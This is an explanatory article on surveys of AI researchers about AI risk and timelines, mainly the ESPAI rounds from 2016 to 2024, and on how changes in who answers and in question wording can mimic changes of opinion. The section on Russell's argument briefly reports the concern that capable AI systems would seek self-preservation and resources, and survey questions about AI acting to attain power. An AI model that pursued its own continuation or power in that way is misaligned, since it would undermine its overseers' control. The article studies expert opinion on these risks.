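# Changing respondent pools and the tracking of expert opinion on AI risk

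## Surveys of AI researchers and the trend read from them

Surveys of AI researchers collect the expectations of people who study or build artificial intelligence about when machines will match human workers, what good or harm will follow, and how likely a catastrophe is. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 under the researcher Katja Grace. The organisers asked almost the same questions each time, and the answers have changed. In 2016 the respondents' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date was 2042. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median probability that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a comparably severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%.

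Readers usually take shifts in results between survey rounds as changes of mind, and they may be right. But results can also shift because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. The part of a shift that arises this way is called a composition effect. AI Impacts contacts a new set of people in each round, the field they come from has grown quickly, and a smaller share of them now replies. Composition effects matter a good deal for AI risk because nobody can yet measure alignment difficulty (how hard it is to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend), so people treat the direction of expert opinion as evidence in its own right.

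### What a survey measures

A survey's target population is the set of people whose opinion the surveyors claim to describe. News reports tend to describe ESPAI's as "AI researchers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, describes it more exactly as people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or journals. Many people who work on AI never publish at such venues, so ESPAI cannot reach them.

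Surveyors need a list of people to contact, called the sampling frame. No register of AI researchers exists, so Grace's team builds its list from published papers. For the 2023 round, the team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at any of six venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. For the 2022 round, it used 2021 papers from two venues and invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey was sharing the pool. The team rebuilds the frame for each round, so a researcher who publishes one year and not the next drops off it, regardless of their views on AI.

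The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. In 2023, 1,607 of the 20,066 addresses failed, leaving 18,459 working ones. The team received 2,778 responses and so reports a rate of 15%. If the failed addresses were included, the rate would be just under 14%. The team counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing and 2,650 reached the end. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply differ in opinion from those who don't, an error called nonresponse bias.

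Surveys that track opinion over time either put the same questions to a new set of people each time (a repeated cross-section) or return to the same people (a panel). ESPAI is a repeated cross-section. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that round as a rerun of the 2016 and 2022 surveys with nearly identical questions. Some researchers have now taken part more than once, but the published trend compares everyone who answered in one round with everyone who answered in the next. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a current example of a panel, and its forecasts appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A panel shows which members changed their forecasts, but a change in an ESPAI figure alone is not enough to tell whether any individual's view changed.

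The choice between median and mean also matters, because most people give small probabilities of disaster and a minority give very large ones. Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 80 per cent. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, while the mean is about 16%, and the two highest answers account for most of that mean. The real answers from 2023 were similar. On the most general version of the extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures as a baseline for a poll of an audience at Harvard.

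A change in one answer can affect the mean and the median very differently. If the person who said 80% had said 30%, the mean would fall to about 10% and the median would not change. If the middle person had said 10% instead of 5%, the median would double and the mean would rise by about half a point.

### The four rounds

The table below compares the survey rounds. The figures for 2016 to 2023 come from Grace and her colleagues and from AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which Grace wrote in October 2025. The 2024 figures come from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, which covered the paper on that round after AI Impacts published it in September 2026. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is ESPAI's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

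| Round | Venues where invited authors had published | People invited | People who answered | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two | – | 259 on the HLMI question | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 2061 | Not asked in this form; 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes |
| June–August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (2059 in the newest paper) | 5% (general wording); 10% (loss-of-control wording) |
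| October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR | 20,066 addresses, 18,459 of them working | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (general); 10% (loss of control); 5% (within 100 years) |
| December 2024 | The same six | 19,874 addresses | 2,052, of whom 1,580 entered the analysis | 10% | 2042 | 10% (general) |

The table's 2022 figure for people invited is calculated from 738 answers and a 17% response rate. For 2016, Grace and her colleagues repeat the number of answers to the HLMI question, which only some respondents received, and don't give the number of people invited. The organisers increased the number of venues from two to six in 2023. In 2024 they removed people they had invited by mistake, which explains the gap between 2,052 and 1,580.

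The HLMI column gives the most quoted result, which people often misdescribe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives 2047 as a "median estimate", but 2047 is the year at which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in sixty. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs and averaged the curves. Every curve counts toward the average, so a change in who answers directly affects the date.

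The date also depends on how the survey framed the question. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and supplied years, and the other half did the reverse. In 2023 the people who supplied years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put it 34 years away. That gap is wider than the 13-year fall in the forecast between 2022 and 2023. The two rounds can still be compared, because both used both versions of the question, and even the later 2023 figure was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But the change between rounds deserves more trust than any single date.

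The fall from 2060 to 2047 is also too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues tested it among the respondents who had supplied years, using a method that trims the most extreme answers, and found a difference of about 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). A test like this can show that the 2023 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2022 respondents, but not whether people changed their minds or different people answered.

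HLMI forecasts moved steadily earlier, but answers to other questions did not. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which ought to be close to the same event as HLMI. The year by which they gave this an even chance was in the late 2130s in the 2016 round, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Forecasts for concrete tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, shifted by an average of one year between 2022 and 2023, with 21 of 32 moving earlier and 11 moving later. Later rounds put 15 of 18 tasks further off than the 2016 round did.

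The share of respondents who think society should give more priority to AI safety research rose in every survey, from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Of that 23-point rise, 19 points came between the first two surveys, which were six years apart.

### Three wordings of the extinction question

In every round of its survey, AI Impacts has asked how good or bad the long-run effect of HLMI would be. Respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, the worst of which is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for that outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023 the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave the outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers about the worst outcome therefore became milder in the same year that the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

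The more direct question dates from 2022. Its subject is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and it exists in three versions, of which each respondent receives one at random:

- The general wording concerns the probability that future AI advances cause this outcome.
- The loss-of-control wording concerns the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes it.
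- The hundred-year wording repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts introduced it in 2023.

The general wording of the question had a median answer of 5% in both 2022 and 2023, while the loss-of-control wording had a median of 10% in both years. This is odd, because losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than the catastrophe from all AI-related causes. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific mechanism makes the danger easier to picture. The 2022 groups were also small, with 149 people answering the general wording and 162 the loss-of-control wording, compared with 1,321 and 661 in 2023.

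All three versions of the question cover more than extinction, but most retellings leave this out. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in early January 2024 reported the 2023 result as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. AI Impacts itself lists the question's breadth among the survey's limitations, because it is unclear how much of the probability respondents assign to literal extinction and how much to a permanent loss of human power. It also notes some evidence that extinction is the smaller share.

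### How far the median moved

The surveys use three wordings of the question, so it is easy to misread the trend by comparing medians across wordings. Concern seems unchanged over two years if the 2022 loss-of-control median (10%) is compared with the 2024 general median (10%), but seems to double in one year if the 2022 general median (5%) is compared with the 2023 loss-of-control median (10%). Both comparisons are invalid because they mix wordings. On the general wording alone, the median was 5% in 2022, 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

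The median did double, but the answers as a whole moved much less. On the same wording, the mean rose from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024. The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance also rose less sharply than the median. In 2023 it was 47% for the general wording, 51% for loss of control and 41% for the hundred-year version, an average of between 46% and 47% when weighted by the number of respondents to each. Portfolio gives the 2024 share for all three wordings together as 51%. If the wordings went out in similar proportions in both rounds, the share rose by four or five percentage points.

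Such a small shift could double the median because people give probabilities in round numbers. Answers cluster at 5% and 10%, with few between, so the median moves from 5% to 10% once the share of answers at 10% or above passes one half. That share was just under half in 2023 and just over half in 2024. The same thing happens in the example of the nine researchers when the middle person changes their answer from 5% to 10%. Although the median did double, saying so is misleading about how much opinion changed.

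Comparisons between different surveys are riskier still. ESPAI respondents have been split about evenly on the pace of AI progress. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. In 2024, 34% chose each. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Plotted together, these figures would suggest a large shift in opinion within two years. Some of it may be real, since AI systems advanced a great deal in the meantime. But the newer survey had different respondents and asked a different question, and ESPAI did not offer "slowing or stopping" as an answer.

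ESPAI's questions have barely changed between surveys, which removes the largest of these problems, but the mix of respondents can still vary. A modest change in who was invited or who replied could have produced a shift of four or five respondents in a hundred, or could equally have hidden a larger one. Observers disagree about which way the sample leans. Critics suspect that worried researchers are keener to answer, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the response rate fell from 15% to 10% and the median on the general wording rose from 5% to 10%. These figures don't show how much of that rise came from researchers changing their minds and how much from different researchers answering.

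## What the surveys have asked about alignment difficulty

The median estimate of the probability of extinction doubled by the end of 2024, but it does not measure how hard alignment is. People who quote the surveys often confuse the two, and they tend to confuse both with the chance that researchers solve alignment in time and the date when advanced AI arrives. Two experts can agree on one of these four quantities and disagree on the other three.

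### Difficulty, solution, catastrophe and timing

Experts who agree on how hard alignment is can still disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. Suppose two experts, Mara and Tomas, both think that alignment is much harder than other problems in AI and needs about twenty years of concentrated work. Mara expects HLMI in forty years and gives researchers a 90% chance of solving alignment by then. If they fail, she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, because she expects people to notice the trouble and withdraw the systems. Her probability of a catastrophe from failed alignment is therefore 10% × 20%, or 2%. Tomas expects HLMI in fifteen years, gives researchers a 50% chance of solving alignment by then, and puts the chance of a catastrophe after a failure at 40%. His probability is 50% × 40%, or 20%, which is ten times Mara's.

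Experts can also give the same probability of catastrophe while disagreeing about how hard alignment is. Suppose a third expert, Lena, thinks alignment is easier than most problems in AI and gives researchers a 95% chance of solving it in time, but agrees with Tomas that a failure would have a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. Her probability of catastrophe is 5% × 40% = 2%, the same as Mara's.

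The expected date of HLMI also affects estimates of catastrophe. If Mara came to expect HLMI in fifteen years and accepted Tomas's even odds of a solution, her probability of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 10%, even though she thought alignment just as hard as before. ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 rounds. That change alone would probably raise the extinction estimates somewhat, so their rise is weak evidence that researchers now find alignment harder.

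ESPAI covers the four quantities unevenly. The HLMI question is about timing, and the extinction question is about catastrophe, although its general wording also includes causes other than failed alignment, such as people using AI as a weapon. ESPAI has no repeated question on the chance of a solution in time. The nearest items are from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. They also asked whether users of typical leading systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, and 61% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. These answers bear on how far people will be able to check and trust AI systems, but they can't be used to work out how likely respondents think a solution is.

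### Russell's argument and the answers to it

Respondents have rated difficulty directly in only one ESPAI question. It is the last of three about an argument that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2014. Respondents first read a summary of the argument. Russell worries that machines will become very good at making decisions, whether or not they are conscious. He argues that the goals people give a machine may not match human values, which are hard to define, and that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with whatever task it has.

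Russell adds the mathematical point that a system optimising a quantity that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. A machine that runs a factory for maximum output, with nothing in its goal about the river next door, may use up the river. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

Respondents then answer three questions about the argument. These are "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?", how valuable it is to work on the problem today compared with other problems in AI, and "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?" Each has five answer options. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) and *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) use the same wording for the argument, questions and answer options.

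The table below shows the answers. The 2016 figures come from the blog Slate Star Codex, the 2022 figures from AI Impacts, and the 2023 figures from Grace and colleagues. A dash means the source's text gives no figure for that answer.

| Question | Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | Not a real problem | 11% | 4% | – |
| | Not an important problem | 19% | 14% | – |
| | Moderately important | 31% | 24% | – |
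| | Very important | 34% | 37% | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Value of working on it today | Much less valuable | – | 10% | – |
| | Less valuable | – | 30% | – |
| | Equally valuable | – | 33% | – |
| | More valuable | – | 19% | – |
| | Much more valuable | – | 8% | – |
| Difficulty | Much easier | – | 5% | – |
| | Easier | – | 9% | – |
| | As hard as other problems | – | 29% | – |
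| | Harder | – | 31% | 36% |
| | Much harder | – | 26% | 21% |

In both 2022 and 2023, 57% of respondents rated the alignment problem "harder" or "much harder", although the share choosing "much harder" fell five points and the share choosing "harder" rose five. Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2016 rated the problem as less difficult, so the increase came between 2016 and 2022. The combined share did not change over the following year, when the HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier.

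Answers about importance moved more. The share who called the problem very important or among the most important in the field went from 39% in 2016 to 58% in 2022 and 54% in 2023. The share who chose the highest answer rose from 5% to 21%, then fell to 13%. If the Russell questions went to about as many people as the question on the priority of safety research did (263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023), chance in who received them could produce a difference of roughly five or six points between those rounds. The five-point fall in "much harder" is within that range, and the eight-point fall in the highest importance answer is somewhat outside it. The rise in importance ratings since 2016 is much too large to be chance.

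Many people who think the problem important and hard don't think it deserves extra work now. In 2022, 27% of respondents said that working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems, and 40% said it was less valuable. The share who thought it at least as valuable was 60%, up from a third in 2016 by AI Impacts' summary. The answers depend on timing as well as difficulty, since a researcher who expects HLMI in sixty years may reasonably prefer to wait until the systems in question are easier to study.

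The difficulty question is a limited measure of how hard alignment is. Its scale is relative, so one respondent's "much harder" could mean twice as hard and another's a hundred times as hard. Russell refers to the values of the whole human race, which are harder to align a system with than the intentions of its developers and users. His argument also combines a claim about badly specified goals with one about machines seeking resources, and respondents who accept only one cannot indicate that.

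### When the same words mean something else

AI Impacts has tried to keep its questions the same across surveys. In 2016 a typing error made one version of the HLMI question refer to forty years where the matching questions referred to fifty, and Grace and colleagues kept the error in later rounds for consistency. Measuring a trend requires identical wording, but what the words refer to can change between surveys.

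Answers to a question about how hard alignment is "compared to other problems in AI" can shift because the other problems change. Suppose a researcher consistently thinks that alignment needs twenty years of work. In 2016 she compares it with five other open problems that she thinks need 2, 5, 8, 15 and 30 years. Alignment is harder than four of them, so she answers "harder". Some years later the field has solved the three easiest. Alignment now falls between the remaining two, so she answers "as hard as other problems", and a survey would record a drop in perceived difficulty.

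The same researcher's answer could also move from "harder" to "much harder" if general-purpose language models made all five of the other problems much easier and did little for alignment. Which effect is larger depends on whether respondents compare alignment with the problems that remain open or with AI problems in general, and AI Impacts does not tell them which to use. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, so the comparison probably shifted for many people. The steady 57% could mean that views of alignment stayed the same, or that they changed and the shift in comparison cancelled the change out.

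Respondents may also have come to understand the question differently. When Russell wrote, few people outside a small research community discussed the problem. By 2023 many researchers used the word "alignment" for the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Respondents read in Russell's argument that a machine's goals may not be "perfectly aligned" with human values. The phrase "alignment problem" doesn't appear there, but those who work on language models could easily take "aligned" to refer to the work they know. Respondents thinking of today's chatbots may judge the problem manageable, while those thinking of the far more capable systems Russell was writing about may judge it very hard.

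Reports of the results also use different names for the problem. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues presented the answers under the heading "How worthy and hard is the alignment problem?", and a post on the forum LessWrong, *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, used the heading "The alignment problem". The 2025 journal version changed the heading to "Russell's Description of a Key Concern with Highly Advanced AI". The newer heading is more accurate, since respondents judged one argument, not everything that researchers now call alignment.

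A similar problem affects the question on AI safety research. Respondents say how much society should prioritize this research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized", a baseline that rises as society's efforts grow. The share who wanted more priority was close to 70% in each round from 2022 to 2024, so if efforts grew over those two years, the level of priority respondents thought right must have risen by about as much.

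### How far wording alone moves answers

AI Impacts often gives two versions of a question to randomly chosen groups within the same round, so differences between the groups come from the wording or chance. The table below lists the clearest cases and compares two questions about nearly the same outcome. The 2016 figures are medians, and the 2023 dates come from the averaged probability curves.

| Round | Forecast | One version | Another version |
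|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Years until an even chance that machines outperform people at everything | 40, when the question concerned all tasks | 90, when it concerned all occupations |
| 2016 | Chance of this within 20 years | 10%, for all tasks | 0.01%, for all occupations |
| 2023 | Years until an even chance of HLMI | 17, when respondents supplied years | 34, when they supplied probabilities |
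| 2023 | Year with an even chance | 2047, for all tasks | 2116, for all occupations |
| 2023 | Mean probability of an outcome as bad as extinction | 16.2%, as a question of its own | 9%, as one of five outcomes sharing 100% |

Grace and colleagues use a fixed-probabilities framing, in which respondents supply years, and a fixed-years framing, in which they supply probabilities. In 2023, 875 people supplied years for HLMI and 837 supplied probabilities. The fixed-years framing has produced later forecasts in every round for which the team has reported the comparison. In 2016, the median respondent asked for years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave it only a 30% chance over the same period. Respondents may take the numbers printed in the question as hints about what answer is sensible. Grace and colleagues say they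 don't know which framing is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight.

It is unclear why forecasts for automating all occupations come so much later than forecasts for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows several others about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem further away. People may also picture more physical work when they think of occupations, or answer about when employers will adopt the machines rather than when the machines could do the work.

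Some changes of wording don't matter. In 2023, half of the people asked the question on safety research saw an extra example, about biases in AI models, and their answers did not differ significantly from those of the other half.

Keeping the wording of a question the same across surveys cancels out wording effects only if those effects stay the same size, and in ESPAI they have not. The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations was about 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The mean answers to the two questions about outcomes as bad as extinction were close in 2022, at 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the direct one, but a year later the first had fallen by five points and the second had barely changed. Whether researchers seemed to have become less worried therefore depended on which question was followed.

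Changes in wording also make the surveys harder to compare. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, using a modified version of the 2016 questions. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI. AI Impacts warns against comparing much of the 2019 data directly, because Zhang's team altered many questions, including the definition of HLMI. The lower 2019 figure therefore may not reflect a temporary rise in optimism.

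A 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite among the caveats to their own results, found a far larger effect. Karger's team asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction from AI. Some of them first saw the odds of other unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. A reduction of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million. Because the test combined the examples with the new answer format, it does not show which contributed more.

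In its methods FAQ, AI Impacts argues that this is unlikely to be a big issue for ESPAI. Respondents who believed the chance was one in a million, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, so it is hard to see why they would write 5%. Many respondents also answered 10%, 50% and so on, which would be strange if the answers near 5% were really tiny probabilities. The FAQ adds that its author knows of only one study that found the effect, and that answers in the "1 in X" form might not be more reliable. Finally, if a few examples of rare events were enough to lower people's estimates, those who had thought hardest about AI risk should give lower numbers. In 2023 they gave higher ones, with a median of 9% on the extinction question against 5% for those who had thought about it little.

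The argument about whole numbers works well against the idea that respondents mistyped a tiny probability, though some answers of 0% and 1% may well stand for much smaller ones, as the FAQ says. It works less well against the possibility that people have no settled number in mind and take their cue from the form of the question. Such people may answer 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth taking seriously". The last argument is also weaker than it looks, because worried people may think about the subject more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. They allow in their paper that the answer format might have a similar effect on AI researchers, though researchers' training may make them less susceptible. A survey that randomly assigned AI researchers to different answer formats would show how large the effect is.

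Even without Karger's result, the effects of ordinary differences in wording are large compared with the changes between rounds. In 2023 the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 41% to 51% across the three wordings of the extinction question, although part of that spread reflects real differences in what the wordings cover. The rise from 2023 to 2024 was four or five points, so a change in who answers could account for the whole rise even if its effect were much smaller than that of a change in wording. It would also be harder to detect, because AI Impacts can randomize wordings within a round but cannot randomize which year researchers answer in.

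## Changed minds and changed respondents

Analysts can estimate how much of a change between survey rounds comes from a different mix of respondents. Demographers solved the same problem for death rates, which can rise even as people of every age grow healthier if old people make up a larger share of the population. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split the difference between two rates into a part due to the rates within groups and a part due to the groups' relative sizes. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate her formula and compare it with the regression methods that economists use for the same purpose.

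### Kitagawa's decomposition

To use the method on two survey rounds, an analyst sorts the respondents of both rounds into the same groups. For each group, let s be its share of all respondents and m its average answer, with 1 and 2 marking the rounds. Then:

change in the overall mean = sum over groups of ½(s₁ + s₂) × (m₂ − m₁) + sum over groups of ½(m₁ + m₂) × (s₂ − s₁)

The first sum gives the change within groups by multiplying each group's average share by the change in its average answer. The second gives the composition effect by multiplying each group's average answer by the change in its share. Multiplying out the brackets cancels the cross terms and leaves s₂m₂ − s₁m₁ for each group, so the two sums always add up to the whole change. The size of the composition effect depends on the grouping, so sorting the same respondents by country will usually give a different figure from sorting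 them by research topic.

In a hypothetical field, safety specialists put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 30% on average and everyone else puts it at 8%. In the first round, specialists make up 10% of respondents, so the mean is 0.10 × 30 + 0.90 × 8 = 10.2%. In the second, they make up 25%, so the mean is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 8 = 13.5%. Neither group's average has changed, so the first sum is zero. In the second sum, specialists contribute 30 × 0.15 = 4.5 points and everyone else contributes 8 × (−0.15) = −1.2 points, for a total of 3.3 points. A newspaper could accurately report that the average estimate had risen by about a third, even though nobody had changed their mind.

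With only two groups, the composition effect is the change in one group's share multiplied by the gap between the groups' averages, here 0.15 × 22 = 3.3. This gives a quick check on real results, such as the 2.1-point rise in the mean answer to ESPAI's general extinction question between 2023 and 2024. If AI researchers fell into two groups 22 points apart, the more worried group's share would have had to grow by nine to ten percentage points to produce the whole rise. If the gap were only 10 points, its share would have had to grow by 21 percentage points, which is much harder to believe over fourteen months.

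A change in the mix of respondents can also hide a real change in opinion, as the second row of the table below shows. In the third row, both groups become less worried, but the mean still rises. Changes are in percentage points.

| Invented case | Specialists' share | Specialists' average | Everyone else's average | Overall mean | Change within groups | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
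| Nobody changes their mind | 10% to 25% | 30%, unchanged | 8%, unchanged | 10.2% to 13.5% | 0 | +3.3 |
| Both groups grow more worried | 25% to 10% | 30% to 36% | 8% to 11% | 13.5%, unchanged | +3.53 | −3.53 |
| Both groups grow less worried | 10% to 25% | 30% to 28% | 8% to 7% | 10.2% to 12.25% | −1.18 | +3.23 |

In the second case, the survey organisers might have started inviting authors from more conferences, few of them safety specialists. The specialists' average rises by 6 points and everyone else's by 3. Weighted by the groups' average shares of 17.5% and 82.5%, these rises add about 3.5 points to the mean. The fall in the specialists' share lowers the mean by the same amount, so the published figure doesn't change. Readers would conclude that opinion was stable, although concern had risen in both groups.

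Kitagawa's formula uses the average of the two rounds as its standard, but other standards are possible. Suppose that specialists grow from 10% to 25% of respondents and their average estimate rises from 30% to 40%, while everyone else stays at 8%. The overall mean rises by 5.8 points, from 10.2% to 16%. With the first round as the standard, the specialists' changed opinion accounts for 0.10 × 10 = 1 point and their larger share for 0.15 × 22 = 3.3 points. The remaining 1.5 points come from the interaction of the two changes. Kitagawa also described a three-component version, which reports this interaction separately. The two-component version divides it equally, giving 1.75 points to changed opinion and 4.05 to composition. Neither version is more correct, but an organisation that tracks opinion over many rounds needs to use the same one throughout.

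Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only group proportions and rates, so nobody has to release individual data. This is useful for surveys of AI researchers, many of whom would not want colleagues to see their answers. If AI Impacts published the size and average answer of each group of respondents in each round, anyone could do the calculation.

Kitagawa's method does not work on medians, because a field's median is not a weighted sum of its groups' medians, and the most quoted change, from 5% to 10%, is a change in a median. But she designed the method for rates, and the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance is a rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that 85% of specialists and 40% of everyone else give at least 10%. If specialists make up 16% of respondents, the overall share is 47%. If they make up 25%, it is 51%. Those are close to the real shares for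 2023 and 2024, which were just below and just above half, and the median doubles when the share passes half. A nine-point rise in the specialists' share of respondents could therefore double the median without any change of opinion, though nothing here shows that such a rise occurred.

The formula can divide a change in the combined chance of HLMI by a particular year, such as 2047, between composition and changed minds, because that chance is an ordinary mean. The date at which the combined curve reaches 50% is not a mean. That date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and an analyst cannot simply assign some of those years to composition and the rest to changed minds.

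### Newcomers and leavers

Sociologists have closely studied one form of composition effect, cohort replacement, in which a population's average opinion moves because the people who enter it differ from the people who leave. *Testing the Demographic Theory of Attitude Change*, a study of trends in American attitudes between 1972 and 1996, distinguishes two requirements for this. The number of people born after some date must grow, and something must make them differ persistently from the people already there. If newcomers adopt the prevailing views within a year or two, replacement has little lasting effect.

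Suppose that each year a tenth of the researchers in a field leave and the same number join. If those who leave give an average probability of 6% and those who join give 14%, the field's mean rises by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 of a point a year, although no individual changes their answer. After five such years, the mean would be 4 points higher. A growing field can shift in the same way even if nobody leaves.

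In *Analyzing repeated surveys*, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh (1997) shows how to separate the effects of turnover among respondents from those of individuals changing their minds in repeated cross-sections. He had earlier used the General Social Survey to study attitudes to gender roles in the United States from 1972 to 1988. Americans moved away from traditional views over those years, and he found that both turnover and individual change had contributed substantially. Turnover added to the trend steadily, while the contribution of individual change was erratic from one survey to the next.

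That pattern suggests a rough test, which is that steady drift points to turnover and a sudden jump points to people changing their minds. ESPAI's HLMI forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about a year. By this test, that looks like a change of mind, and the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys is an obvious reason for it. But the test works for a national population because births and deaths change it slowly. The population that AI Impacts surveys can change abruptly, as it did in 2023 when the organisers went from two venues to six, so a sudden jump could also come from a change in who was surveyed.

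According to *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), recent work on the United States finds that most opinion change comes from young people replacing older ones. Gay rights is an exception, because individuals seem to have changed their minds in large numbers. *Measuring change and stability in personal culture using panel data* sets out rival theories of opinion change. On one view, people hold settled opinions that they rarely revise, so the public changes only as generations pass. On another, many people have no settled opinion and construct an answer during the interview from what public figures are currently saying. Evidence from other subjects does not settle how far experts in a fast-moving field follow the usual pattern. AI researchers receive new evidence about their subject every month, which is a reason to expect more individual change among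 them than among the general public. But if some of them construct a probability of extinction on the spot, their answers could follow the news without any deeper change in belief.

Analysts with several rounds of survey data can estimate the effect of turnover by regressing each answer on the survey year and the year the respondent entered the field. Suppose that, among people surveyed in the same year, answers are on average 0.4 points higher for each later year of entry, and that respondents' average year of entry moves from 2012 to 2017. Turnover then accounts for 5 × 0.4 = 2 points of the change in the mean, and the regression attributes the rest to the survey year.

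The 0.4 is hard to interpret. Recent entrants might be more worried because they trained while AI was advancing quickly, and they may stay worried. Or they might be more worried because they are junior, and become less worried with experience, as their predecessors did. In the second case, the field's mean would rise only if its members became less experienced on average. More data cannot separate the two explanations, because a researcher's years in the field always equal the survey year minus the year of entry. Someone who first published in 2015 and answers in 2023 has eight years' experience, and none of these numbers can change unless another does. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* describes this as the central problem for all research that tries to separate the effects of age, date and generation, and reports little agreement on how to deal with it. Each proposed solution needs an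 assumption from outside the data.

### Groups that persuasion can change

Kitagawa's formula is exact arithmetic, but its two parts correspond to changed minds and changed respondents only if people stay in their groups. In the invented field, a researcher can become a safety specialist. Suppose the same 100 researchers answer both rounds. In the first round, 10 of them are specialists, who average 30%, and the other 90 average 8%. Before the second round, 15 of the 90 read about alignment, raise their estimates from 8% to 30% and start to work on safety. The second round then has 25 specialists who average 30% and 75 others who average 8%.

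In this case the same 100 people answered both times, and the mean rose from 10.2% to 13.5% only because 15 of them raised their estimates by 22 points each (15 × 22 ÷ 100 = 3.3). Every number that enters the formula is the same as before, so the change within groups is still zero and the formula counts the whole 3.3 points of persuasion as a composition effect.

This difficulty affects ESPAI because the groupings most closely connected with opinions about risk are of this kind. In 2023, respondents who had thought hardest about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extinction, so an analyst could group the respondents in each round by how hard they had thought about it and see how far the mix had shifted. But a researcher who studied the subject for the first time and became worried would move from one group to the other, and the analyst would count that move as a change in the sample. The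 analysis would then understate how many people had changed their minds, and would do so most when arguments about risk were spreading fastest.

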